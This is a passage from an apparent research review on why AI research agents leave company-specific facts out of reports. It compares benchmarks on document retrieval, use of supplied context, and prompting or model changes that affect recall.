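The effect on the total is large because the task has so few facts. Credit for the undated claim would have raised Llama's recall from 14% to 29%, and its recall of company facts from one in four to two in four. One example can't show how often this happens across the benchmark. Counting correct but incomplete facts in a second score would show how much of the low recall comes from missing details rather than missing facts.

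The agent's design may also have contributed. Its instructions for writing the report require all percentages, costs and metrics, but don't specifically require dates. The agent also splits the documents into passages and stores them, then searches the stored passages by theme when it is time to write and gives the results to the model that writes the report. A fact can therefore be in a file the agent opened and processed, but missing from the context in which the model writes.

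An agent may open a document but not have the relevant text when it writes, which complicates the view that agents read documents but do not use them. If the sentence about waste stayed in the agent's stored notes, the record would show that the agent had opened the PDF, but the agent would have omitted the sentence because its search of those notes failed. A researcher would need to see the exact text the model received at the writing stage before blaming it for neglecting the sentence. CL-bench avoids this problem because it gives the model the whole context at once.

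### What the model wrote instead

A fact missing from a model's output doesn't show that the model replaced it from memory. In the drone example, the safety call was missing and nothing replaced it. To conclude that a model fell back on prior knowledge, a researcher has to trace what it wrote to its source.

Some studies skip this step. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of conflicting biomedical information, defines a rate of "over-reliance on parametric knowledge". The researchers first ask a model a question without a document, then with a document that supports the correct answer. The rate is

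*P* = (questions wrong both times) ÷ (questions wrong without the document).

If a model got 100 questions wrong on its own and 30 of them wrong again with the document, its rate would be 30%. Those 30 errors could come from the model relying on its memory or from misunderstanding a document it tried to follow, and the formula counts both the same way.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) examined where models' wrong answers came from. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten altered versions of every article, replacing the real names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Each version stayed consistent; for example, the dead and injured in an accident still added up to the total number of casualties. A model that ignored an altered article and answered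 from memory would tend to give the real-world answer.

When models answered incorrectly, they rarely gave the real-world answer they remembered. On questions that required reasoning and whose answer had been changed, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers from nine models matched the real one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 2% of 325 wrong answers did.

Familiarity still mattered, since all nine models were less accurate on the altered articles, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge affects reasoning in some way more complicated than copying a stored answer, but they do not identify the mechanism. Their results also show that models can use unfamiliar text quite well when the document is short and the question has a definite answer, with Claude getting 92.3% right on the altered articles.

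The test may be somewhat easy for the models, because an article with every name changed gives a model little reason to recall the original. As the researchers replaced more of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were invented and then partly recovered. Mixed articles were harder than wholly invented ones, perhaps because familiar names led the models to recall facts that the text contradicted. John Doe's task also mixes real and invented details, since he asks about a real regulation on behalf of an invented company, but the company's figures don't contradict anything a model is likely to know.

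*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) provides a better test of whether models answer from memory. Three small models answered questions about real subjects after receiving a passage with a false answer planted in it. Of 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 4.3% gave the correct one from memory, and 36.2% were wrong in some other way. Some of those other wrong answers could also have come from memory, so memory probably accounts for at least 4.3% of the total, but the passage clearly had more influence.

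A model may adopt a document's answer without understanding the document. Fouilhé and colleagues found that unrelated prose could have an effect similar to a coherent passage supporting a false claim. A model may follow a text partly because of its length.

*CLBench-V* (2026), which tests models on images as well as text, separates the possible causes more carefully. Based on a manual review of selected failures, it distinguishes "prior override", in which a model relies on prior knowledge that the context contradicts, from cases where the model missed the evidence, attached it to the wrong thing or misapplied it. The paper doesn't report how common each type is. Even this scheme doesn't fit John Doe's report well, because a general sentence about traceability and waste doesn't contradict the PDF and so wouldn't count as prior override.

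The closest case to his comes from CL-bench. A user gave GPT-5.1 an Ontario regulation on lifts and similar machinery and asked which corporation the document kept mentioning. GPT-5.1 named the right organisation, but failed partly because nobody could verify the name from the supplied text. The model presumably used its memory to fill a gap in the document, rather than to override what the document said.

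Tighidet and colleagues found weak evidence of the same habit. When the article didn't contain the information needed to answer a question, models seemed slightly more likely to answer anyway if the article was about real people and events. Most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable, and they didn't all go in the same direction.

The company's files leave many such gaps in a report on food traceability. They don't explain what a lot code is or how other grocers train their staff, so it is reasonable for a model to write those paragraphs from memory or from the web. The model may have written the generic text because the files didn't cover those subjects, and left out the waste figure because it didn't connect food waste to the question. If so, forbidding it to use prior knowledge would shorten the report without adding the missing 8% figure.

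## Whether better access to the documents changes the result

If agents fail because they never reach the right document, giving them the files directly should sharply increase their recall of company facts. If they fail because they base their searches on what they already know, recall should also rise sharply, mostly for facts the model had no reason to look for, though some omissions would remain. If they read the documents but don't use them, recall should change little.

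Testing agents with better access to the documents can show whether finding documents or using them is the bigger problem. To explain why agents searched badly, researchers also need to report which facts the agents gained from that access.

### The same files with and without the applications

*DRBench* directly tests whether better access to files changes the result on all 100 tasks. In one setting, the agent had to fetch files through the company's applications. In the other, it received every file for the task directly.

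| Agent | Recall through applications | Recall with files handed over | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no plan | 36.5% | 38.9% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5, detailed plan | 37.5% | 39.7% | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no plan | 22.6% | 31.0% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, detailed plan | 28.2% | 31.9% | 3.7 |

Three commercial research products also received the files, but all three missed more than half of the reference facts. OpenAI's Deep Research, running on GPT-5, recalled 42.0%, Google's Gemini 40.9% and Perplexity 34.2%.

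Some of that shortfall has nothing to do with the files, because the reference facts include public ones, and the agents that worked through the applications with a detailed plan recovered none of those. GPT-5's scores imply that about 63% of the reference facts are private, so an agent that found every private fact and nothing public would score 63%. Against that ceiling, GPT-5 without a plan fell 26.5 points short when it used the applications, and direct access recovered 2.4 of those points, or 9%. DeepSeek fell 40.4 points short and recovered 8.4, or 21%. If the private share is 88%, as GPT-4o's scores imply, the recovered fractions drop to 5% and 13%. (Both calculations assume that the agents found no public facts in either setting, which the researchers don't report for these runs.)

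GPT-5's gain of 2.4 points may not be real. It is smaller than the three-point difference between two recall figures that the same paper gives for one GPT-4o configuration. DeepSeek's gain of 8.4 points is harder to dismiss.

GPT-5 probably had little to gain from being given the files directly because it could already reach most of them. Each task has about ten short files, and the agent calls the applications directly from code. DeepSeek seems to have had more trouble deciding where to look. When it worked through the applications, a detailed plan raised its recall by 5.6 points, two-thirds of the gain from giving it the files. Once it had the files, the plan added less than a point. The benchmark's developers blame multi-step navigation and switching between applications, which they think hurt weaker models more. That is plausible, but they compared only two models.

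Access also explains part of the difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Without a plan, GPT-5 led by 13.9 points when both used the applications and by 7.9 when both had the files, so more than half of its lead came from something other than access to the documents.

The test doesn't fully establish that agents read documents without using them, because passing a file to the agent doesn't guarantee that its text is in the model's context when the model writes. The paper doesn't rule out that the runs with direct access kept the agent's usual search of its stored passages. If they did, the search could still miss a sentence about food waste, and the remaining omissions could include both facts the model ignored and facts the search failed to return.

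### More rounds of research

An agent could also miss a file because it stops before reaching it. DRBench tested this by giving GPT-5 up to 15, 30 or 50 rounds on a subset of 15 tasks. Without a plan, GPT-5's recall was 39.5% with 15 rounds, 28.8% with 30 and 37.1% with 50. With a detailed plan, it was 44.4%, 31.6% and 38.2%.

The researchers suggest that extra exploration brings in noise, and that an agent with a still larger budget partly recovers. That kind of explanation could fit almost any sequence of rises and falls. The experiment also has only 15 tasks. Finding one more fact in a task with six reference facts raises the average by 1.1 points, and the researchers give no margin of error for this experiment. The dip at 30 rounds occurs both with and without a plan, so it may not be pure chance. In the runs without a plan, the share of distractors in the reports also fell, from 6.9%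 at 15 rounds to 1.4% at 30, so those reports may have contained less company data of every kind. GPT-5 did not reliably benefit from a larger budget.

A larger study of web-style puzzles points to the same conclusion. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with the same search tool on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of the agents' searches turned up no new relevant document, even counting any pages they opened afterwards. This suggests that an agent whose first queries go wrong seldom recovers by sending more. It doesn't show that searching does harm, since an agent that can't find the answer has a reason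 to keep looking.

One result, however, suggests that more searching may help. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in two agent programs on 24 tasks for *DRBench Pro*, a benchmark of reports on encyclopedia subjects that is unrelated to ServiceNow's. In their own program, the model made about 10 searches per task and scored 45.4% for coverage of the subject. In Open Deep Research, LangChain's open-source program, it made about 134 and scored 57.1%. But the second program searched the live web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and its reports were five times as long, so it is hard to say how much the extra searches contributed to the higher score.

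### Ten sales accounts at Salesforce

*Don't Stop Early*, by Choubey and colleagues at Salesforce, tested the effect of access on real company data. Several agent programs wrote briefings on ten customers, first with web search only and then with added search of Salesforce's internal documents, customer records and messages. With GPT-4.1 as the backbone model, internal search raised the score for internal information, one of four measures, from 0.55 to 0.89 for the paper's own system, from 0.48 to 0.70 for the open-source program DeerFlow, and from 0.44 to 0.64 for Open Deep Research.

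A score of 0.55 for internal information is odd for a system with no internal access. The scoring rules explain how it could happen. A briefing can earn 100 points, which the researchers divide by 100:

- Up to 50 points are for signs of inside knowledge, such as details of a deal, the names of people at the customer who favour the product, or Salesforce's internal vocabulary.
- Up to 30 are for depth, such as a roadmap for installing the software.
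- Up to 20 are for five checks against the facts of the account, such as which Salesforce products the customer owns.

The published rules award the first 80 points for including details and don't mention checking where those details came from. A briefing could earn some of the points with details from a press release or a good guess. OpenAI's and Gemini's research products, which had no access to the internal documents, scored 0.54 and 0.58.

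The score can also rise sharply without any internal data. GPT-4.1 scored 0.08 with ordinary web search and 0.55 inside Salesforce's system when still limited to the web. That increase of 0.47 is larger than the 0.34 that internal search then added. The score evidently measures how specifically a briefing discusses the customer, whether or not the details are private.

The gains from internal search are still informative, because only the tools changed within each program. But Open Deep Research gained much less than Salesforce's system with the same model and internal tools. On the coverage checklist, scored from 1 to 5, Open Deep Research averaged 3.41 with internal search, while Salesforce's system averaged 3.99 without it. How an agent organised its research mattered more for that checklist than whether it could see the company's records. However, ten accounts is a small sample, and the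 researchers were testing their own system on a measure they had also designed.

### Removing one obstacle at a time

HERB, the simulated software company that Choubey and colleagues built in 2025, varies access in finer steps. It has 815 answerable questions, such as which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a product. The researchers tested models in four conditions:

| Model | Agent searches all company data | Agent searches one product's data | Model reads all of that product's data | Model reads only the needed evidence |
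|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 58.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 43.4 | 38.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.3 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 70.1 |

Scores are out of 100. One product's data is about 3% of the company's, and the needed evidence is about 6% of that.

For Gemini, searching was the main obstacle. It scored 41.9 when it had to search a product's data and 76.6 when it could read all of it. Removing the irrelevant material added only another 9 points.

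GPT-4o and Llama did worse when they read all the documents than when they searched them. Llama scored 35.3 when it searched and 18.2 when it read everything. It scored 70.1 when given only the needed evidence, so it could understand the evidence once someone had picked it out. A company that pastes whole folders into the context to fix generic reports could therefore help one model and hurt another.

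No model was perfect even with exactly the right evidence. The researchers examined 50 questions on which Gemini had scored zero with that evidence. In 32 it reasoned wrongly, in 16 it used only part of the evidence, and in 2 it gave no answer. A typical reasoning error was to assume that people who discussed an earlier release had also worked on it. When asked which customer had the most active bugs, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 counted reopened bugs but ignored ones nobody had ever fixed.

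Choubey and colleagues write that models in this condition rely on their own reasoning and their parametric knowledge of how companies work. But the errors they describe don't require that explanation. A model that confuses a discussion with authorship has misread the evidence, and one that leaves a count half-finished has used only part of it. Without any documents, GPT-4o scored only 4.6, all of it from questions about content, where a judge can give partial marks for a vague answer. It scored zero on questions about people, customers and files.

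HERB also shows that partial access can make a model worse at recognising questions it can't answer. It includes 699 questions that the company's data can't answer. GPT-4o recognised 88.7% of these when it had no documents, 59.9% when it could read all of a product's data, and only 23.0% when it searched the company's data as an agent. Without documents, a model has an obvious reason to decline. It seems to lose that reason when a search returns related messages, even if none of them contains the answer. John Doe's agent could be in a similar position if it found three memos on food safety and missed the one with the waste figure.

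### Tests that separate finding from using

*DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) expresses the distinction as a product of two probabilities:

*P*(correct) = *P*(*R*) × *P*(*U* | *R*)

Here *R* means that the agent retrieved the needed evidence, and *U* that it then used the evidence correctly. In a pilot study, the researchers always placed the evidence in the context, so that *P*(*R*) was 1, and varied the amount of distracting text. Accuracy fell as that amount increased, so the two factors aren't independent in practice. Retrieving more documents makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but also makes the right one harder to use.

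Liu and colleagues estimated both kinds of failure from the records of their six agents. They counted a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if the agent's searches had never returned a document sufficient for the answer, and as a failure of use if a search had returned one. Retrieval failures made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five agents and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. In most of the retrieval failures, the agent never found even a loosely relevant document. The agents shared one search engine but differed by 26 points in how much of the evidence they found, so their queries must have been responsible for much of the evidence they missed.

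The count of failures to use found documents is probably somewhat too high. Search results contained only the first part of a long document, up to 512 tokens, and the agents opened one to four documents per question on average, so a document could count as found even if the agent never saw the relevant sentence. Some answers counted as failures were also correct except for their formatting.

On the 366 questions where only some agents found sufficient evidence, those agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%, so memory alone almost never produced a correct answer on these questions. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the evidence directly, it answered 87.5% correctly, compared with an average of 59.5% for the six agents that did their own searches.

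Business data gives a similar result. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, wrote 1,680 questions about a simulated retailer whose records are spread over five tables and three collections of text. One question asks for the total revenue from whichever of a seller's products had the highest review rating. The best of ten models answered 51% correctly. The researchers then gave their agent the correct information for one stage of the work at a time. On the hardest questions that needed both tables and text, the results were:

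| What the agent received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 25.5% |
| The right source for each step | 27.2% |
| The right plan | 44.4% |
| The right intermediate answers | 46.9% |
| The exact evidence for each step | 98.7% |

Telling the agent where to look barely helped, because it still had to write a query that returned the right record and then carry the result to the next step. Supplying the evidence removed nearly all the errors. However, the evidence for one of these steps may be a single table cell or a short quotation, which leaves the model little to do. In HERB, the evidence is whole messages and documents that a model has to compare and count, and scores are well below 98.7%.

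Choi and colleagues also checked whether each answer followed from the records the agent had retrieved. They found that 43% of the wrong answers did, meaning the agent had reported faithfully from inadequate or irrelevant records. Only 0.9% of all answers were correct without support from the retrieved records, so the agent almost never answered correctly through lucky recall.

Better search tools can sometimes help a model do almost as well as it does when given the correct evidence. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) let a model search a document collection repeatedly, open documents and look for passages inside them. The model correctly answered 92% of the questions in FinanceBench, which tests knowledge of companies' financial filings. That was within two points of its score when the researchers supplied the correct evidence.

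### From retrieved material to a finished report

Each of these questions has a definite answer and, unlike John Doe's, indicates what to look for in the evidence. DRBench Pro has the closest test of what happens to retrieved facts in an open-ended report. Huang and colleagues used links between Wikipedia articles to derive about 300 checkable items per task, each describing how two subjects are related. For seven models on 24 tasks, they checked which items the retrieved material covered, and then which of those the final report still covered.

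The reports left out 47.0% of the items that the models had retrieved. Qwen3.8 Max kept the most, 65.6%, and Qwen3.7 Plus the least, 36.4%. Judging an agent by its searches would be misleading, because Qwen3.7 Plus fell behind Qwen3.8 Max only after the search. The material Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved covered 52.9% of the main directions of a subject, compared with 49.4% for Qwen3.8 Max, but its reports covered 33.8%, compared with 44.4%.

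This kind of loss isn't always a fault, since most readers don't want a report with 300 facts in it. Qwen3.7 Plus wrote only about 860 words on average, but length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a separate run that asked for 1,200 words, it wrote about a third more and covered slightly less. The subjects are also public, so some of the text may have come from memory, which this test doesn't measure.

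The models kept 66% to 90% of the items one link away from the main subject, but only 16% to 46% of those three links away. The food-waste figure is a little like the distant items, because it bears on a traceability rule only through the link between lot records and spoilage. Even if a model has the figure in its notes, it may leave it out, since the connection isn't obvious.

### The omissions that better retrieval leaves

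Better retrieval prevents omissions that occur because the evidence never reached the model. These omissions often account for most of the failures on questions with a short, definite answer. In DRBench, where the files are few and short, they account for a small share of GPT-5's failures and a larger share of DeepSeek's. A real company's drive is far bigger, so search failures probably cause a larger share of omissions there than in DRBench.

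The remaining problem in an open-ended report is mainly choosing which facts to include. The early DRBench agents that copied whole files recovered nearly every fact without having to choose. An agent that has to choose about a dozen facts must decide that an 8% fall in food waste belongs in an answer about a traceability rule, although John Doe never asked about waste. Some of the recorded omissions are also harmless, because the agent may have chosen a different company fact that would serve John Doe just as well.

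These results count against the stronger form of the view that agents search from what they already know. If narrow searching were GPT-5's main problem, its recall should have risen sharply when it no longer had to search. Prior knowledge could still guide which facts the agent selects for the report. Prior knowledge of what food traceability reports usually contain might lead a model to leave out the waste figure even when it is in the model's notes, just as it would have kept the model from searching for that figure. DRBench's developers could check this with the runs they already have, by listing which facts GPT-5 still missed when it had the files. Distance from the expected topic would be a likely cause if the reports usually included the supplier figure, whose email names the rule, but usually left out the waste figure.

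## Whether instructions change the result

Telling an agent to rely on the company's files does not always prevent a generic report. *DRBench* instructs its agent to rank company sources above the web and base its report on internal documents, yet with GPT-4o the agent still left out most of the company facts.

### The instructions the agent already had

The developers built a preference for internal sources into several stages of the agent's work:

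| Stage | Instruction | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plan (in some runs) | Make use of internal data, with market context from outside | Which topics the agent researches |
| Proposing searches | Give company sources a priority of 0.7 to 1.0 and outside sources 0.4 to 0.7 | The order of the searches |
| Reviewing progress (in some runs) | If the findings lean towards one kind of source, look for the other | Which searches the agent adds |
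| Writing the report | Treat internal documents as the main foundation and use the web for context | Which facts reach the report |

The priority numbers rank kinds of source, regardless of how useful a particular search is. If the model keeps to the two ranges, even a vague search of the company's chat gets at least 0.7, while a precise web search for FSMA 204 gets at most 0.7. The agent runs the proposed searches in order of priority until it finishes them or runs out of rounds, but a high priority can't add a search that the model didn't propose.

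The writing instructions are more likely to help because they apply when the model picks facts for the report. They also require the model to lead with numbers and state only what the documents contain. A model that had the waste sentence and followed these instructions should have reported the 8%. But web pages also count as documents, so the instructions still allow a generic paragraph that cites a trade magazine.

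GPT-5 seems to have followed at least part of this prompt, which asks for calculations such as sums and increases. In the personalisation task, it calculated that loyalty membership had grown by 14.29%. Its estimate of an 11.25% rise in order value also looks like a response to that request.

The paper reports no run without the instructions to prefer internal sources. The low recall shows that these instructions were insufficient, but recall might have been even lower without them. The agent that worked through a web browser had no such instructions in its prompt and found almost nothing, but it is not a fair comparison because it also had to click through to the files. Testing the effect by running GPT-4o on all 100 tasks without the instructions would cost at most $350, based on the developers' estimate of $1.50 to $3.50 per task.

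### Changing how GPT-4o plans

The developers varied the planning instructions. The table shows GPT-4o's recall with each version, with standard errors where the paper gives them. The two columns for 100 tasks come from separate tables in the paper, which give different figures for the agent with no plan.

| Planning | 100 tasks, first table | 100 tasks, second table | 15 tasks, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
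| None | 13.2% | 16.2% | 18.8% ± 2.2 |
| Sub-questions | 13.4% | 18.8% | 13.7% ± 2.3 |
| Detailed plan | 13.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% ± 1.7 |
| Adaptive | 16.0% | – | 19.7% ± 1.7 |
| Sub-questions and adaptive | 14.8% | – | 14.2% ± 2.3 |
| Detailed plan and adaptive | 14.2% | – | 18.8% ± 2.9 |

Adaptive planning, the version with a review after each round, had the highest recall in both sets of runs that included it. But its gain on the 15 tasks was small, and the standard error of that gain is about 2.8 points if the two errors are independent (√(2.2² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.8). The repeated runs therefore give no real evidence of an improvement.

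Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. The model adds up to five searches after each round, so the agent may just have searched more. The request for balance sends an agent with mostly web findings back to the files, but it also sends an agent with mostly company findings to the web, despite the preference for internal sources elsewhere in the prompts.

Neither writing sub-questions first nor writing detailed plans reliably raises recall. Sub-questions lowered recall by 5.1 points on the 15 tasks, but that drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error and may be chance. They raised recall slightly in both sets of results for all 100 tasks. Across the nine models in the second table, sub-questions raised recall for three and lowered it for six, while detailed plans raised it for five and lowered it for four.

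### Attributing the passage to a speaker

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to stop models from answering from memory when given the right passage. In one example, they gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a passage naming Elon Musk as the CEO of Twitter and asked who the CEO was. It answered Jack Dorsey, who held the job in its training data.

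One of their remedies was to present the passage as a statement by someone called Bob and ask for the answer "in Bob's opinion". They reasoned that a question of fact prompts the model to answer from memory, whereas a question about Bob's opinion requires it to read what Bob said. The other remedy was to show the model up to 16 worked examples in which the passage contained a false fact and the answer still followed the passage.

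They tested these remedies with name swaps like those of Longpre and colleagues, on questions the model could answer from memory, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

*M* = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

A model that always followed the passage would score 0%. The results for text-davinci-003 were:

| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples with false facts |
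|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Question ending "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Bob's opinion and an instruction to use the passage | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

The paper's main result, a fall in the ratio from 35.2% to 3.0%, came from combining the attribution to Bob, the instruction and the false examples. The false examples alone lowered the ratio to 7.0%. Ordinary examples raised it, perhaps because the model's memory and the passage agree in them, giving it no reason to prefer the passage.

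Cheng and colleagues later got less encouraging results on a rather different problem, conflicts between a model's memory and its tools. They tried three remedies. The average conflict rate fell from 39.9% to 38.4% with the opinion prompt, to 37.6% with a warning to watch for contradictions, and to 32.0% with additional retrieval. For GPT-4o, the opinion prompt raised the rate slightly, from 14.1% to 14.7%, while additional retrieval lowered it to 11.5%.

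These figures are reported without margins of error, and a lower conflict rate means only that the two answers agreed more often, not that more of them were right. Many of the study's questions were mathematical, and there is little reason to expect that presenting a calculator's output as an opinion would help a model calculate. The study is therefore weak evidence against using the technique on written passages.

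Relying more on the supplied text isn't always better. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that repeating the text can help, but can also do harm when the model should use its own knowledge instead.

The larger problem for John Doe's report is that all these prompts start from a specific question. An agent could generate a question about the food-safety PDF author's view of waste, but only after it had identified waste as relevant.

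### Restricting the model to the supplied text

A more common instruction is to answer only from the documents. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested this instruction on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 125 questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched the correct answer.

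When the prompt contained no facts, the models scored 0.299 if they could use prior knowledge and 0.035 if they were instructed to use only the provided facts. When Canedo supplied facts about an unrelated subject, they scored 0.231 without that instruction and 0.005 with it. Recent models evidently do avoid using prior knowledge when instructed to.

That doesn't show whether the restriction helps when the supplied facts are correct, which is what a company would want to know. Canedo tried to measure this but could not, because the restrictive prompt also required a fixed answer format while the other allowed free text. Changing how the scoring program read free text reversed which prompt appeared better.

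In an earlier version of the experiment, Canedo applied the restriction in the runs with facts but not in the runs without them, and supplying facts appeared to harm answers to the harder questions. The apparent harm disappeared when both sets of runs had the same instruction. A closed-book test of John Doe's question could mislead in a similar way. An agent told to use only the files but given none might write almost nothing, and that wouldn't show how much of its normal report came from memory.

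Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, used a more open request, closer to John Doe's. They gave models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about its subject. They split each answer into single statements and checked whether the supplied text supported each one. For most models, the supported share levelled off at 70% to 75% in English, but two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55%. The unsupported statements include new inferences as well as recalled facts. All the models used the beginning of the text more than the end.

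The researchers then compared several prompts and reported the main results for Llama 3.2 90B. Telling the model to use only the supplied text somewhat reduced its neglect of the later sentences, but a clear gap remained. Asking it to draw evenly on every part of the text worked better, and combining the two instructions gave the most consistent gains.

Asking the model to reason step by step increased the share of the answer that the text supported, but decreased the share of the text that the answer covered. A company that checks only whether the files support its agent's claims would miss this drop in coverage. For example, an agent could write two well-supported sentences about supplier compliance and leave out everything else, including the waste figure.

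### Listing the requirements before answering

CL-bench is a better test of instructions that make a model account for what a source contains, because it puts all the necessary information in the context. In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods on it with GPT-5.1. Some searched the context for relevant passages or reorganised it into summaries, while others had the model criticise its draft or write its own checklist. GPT-5.1 solved between 19.0% and 23.3% of the tasks with these methods, and 22.6% with a plain prompt containing the full context.

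The paper reports running these methods on all 1,899 tasks, but the twelve scores all end in .00, .33 or .67, which suggests about 300 graded answers per method. The standard error would then be about 2.4 points, so the results rule out a large improvement but can't show which methods were slightly better or worse than the plain prompt.

Zhong and colleagues then tested their own method, which has four steps:

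1. The model reads the context and the task, and lists what an acceptable answer must satisfy, without answering yet.
2. It writes an answer with the list in front of it.
3. It checks the answer against each item on the list.
4. It repairs the parts that failed.

They also removed or altered individual steps to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22.6% |
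| List, then answer | 26.1% |
| All four steps | 28.1% |
| All four steps, but with the list written after the answer | 23.7% |
| Answer, check and repair, with no list | 24.3% |
| Generic list, then answer | 23.8% |
| List from a different task, then answer | 19.8% |
| Majority vote over several answers | 24.1% |

Writing the list first accounts for most of the gain. Extra computation probably doesn't explain it, because the majority vote generated slightly more text than the full method but solved fewer tasks. The list also has to come from the right context, since a list from another task gave worse results than no list. With the full method, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 16.1% to 22.3% and the open model Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%.

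In one task, the model had to plan the assembly of a machine part from workshop documents. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.1 wrote a detailed and plausible plan that met 10 of the 19 requirements. It added a step that put the later ones out of sequence, and it accepted a trainee's offer of an impact driver, which the prescribed procedure didn't include. With the full method, it followed the workshop's sequence, refused the tool and met all 19 requirements. The researchers picked this example as an illustration. Three reviewers, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, also checked 100 tasks that had changed from fail to pass and confirmed the change in 92.

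Some of the improvement may come from learning how the benchmark marks answers. Before writing its list, the model was given ten example requirements from other tasks, written like marking criteria. Without those examples, the full method solved 26.7% of tasks, so they account for about 1.5 of the 5.6 percentage points gained.

The method also helped more with local rules, such as formats and procedures, than with facts. The share of fact and content requirements that the model met rose from 73.4% to 77.5%, while the share of local rules it met rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. The smaller gain is more relevant to missing company facts. However, the method generated nearly five times as much text as the plain prompt and took three times as long.

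A good list doesn't guarantee a good answer. The model's own list covered 83% of the requirements that it still failed.

### Why listing has better support

Instructions about which source to prefer work well when two sources disagree. The results on Bob's opinion and on answering only from provided facts both support this. But the model's memory contains no competing figure for the 8% fall in food waste, so such instructions don't apply there.

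There is better evidence that instructions reduce this kind of omission when they make a model list what the source requires, because the list directs its attention to things the question doesn't mention. The gains on CL-bench are moderate but repeated across three models, and checks on the list's content and timing make this explanation fairly convincing. Consistent with this, Tao and colleagues found that asking a model to use a text evenly improved its use of the later parts more than restricting it to that text did. But asking for evidence is not enough. When Canedo had models write out their evidence before the answer, the evidence became slightly more faithful to the supplied facts, but the answers became slightly less accurate.

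Nobody has shown that listing works for a request like John Doe's. The CL-bench contexts contain rules for the answer, whereas the Lee's Market files contain no rule that a report on traceability should mention waste. In their prompt, Zhong and colleagues even tell the model to keep computed results and conclusions off the list. For John Doe's request, the model would need to list the facts themselves. It could go through each file, write down every company-specific figure and its date, and decide whether each figure is relevant to the question before outlining the report. The sub-questions in *DRBench* could not include these facts, because the model wrote them before reading any files.

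Such a list would include many distractors, and the model would still have to connect food waste to traceability. Researchers could test whether the list helps by giving the agent all the files and running it with and without the list, and with and without the preference for internal sources. If listing helps the model choose, recall of company facts should rise without a similar rise in distractors. If both rise, the model is probably copying more of the files into its report.

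## Whether stronger models, training or decoding change the result

Besides changing the instructions, a company can switch to a newer model. If it runs an open model on its own computers, it can also retrain the model or change how the model chooses each word.

Switching models is easier than changing training or decoding, and in *DRBench* it made a bigger difference than any instruction. Training and decoding methods address reliance on prior knowledge more directly, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models.

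### Newer models on unfamiliar documents

CL-bench is useful for tracking progress because its material is mostly new to the models and several teams have run recent models on it. In September 2026, *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported that Tencent's Hy4-preview solved 27.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 27.0%. In May, the Aggregate Digest's newsletter of test results, *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), had listed GPT-5.4 at 27.9%. The table combines these scores with the earlier ones from Dou and colleagues.

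| Developer | Tasks solved, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 23.7%, GPT-5.2 18.1%, GPT-5.4 27.9% |
| Tencent | HY 2.0 17.2%, HY3 23.5%, Hy4-preview 27.6% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 17.6%, Kimi K3 27.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 Max 14.1%, Qwen3.8 23.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro 15.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.8% |

Each developer's latest model in the table beats its earliest by about 4 to 10 points, so newer models tend to use supplied material better. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the tests. Tencent also helped build the benchmark, which may have made it easier for Tencent to train its models for this kind of task. Wu and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the strongest current models may score higher.

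GPT-5.2 is the exception to the upward trend. It scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1, a gap several times larger than the variation between repeated runs of either model. Dou and colleagues observed that GPT-5.2 failed to follow chains of cause and effect in long contexts and often violated constraints stated in the material.

GPT-5.2 did much better on Letta's *Context-Bench*, which tests how well agents retrieve and analyse information from files. In February 2026 it tied for first place with 83%, while Claude Opus 4.5, which had beaten it on CL-bench, scored 59%. A model that is good at finding information in files may therefore be worse than its rivals at applying what a document says.

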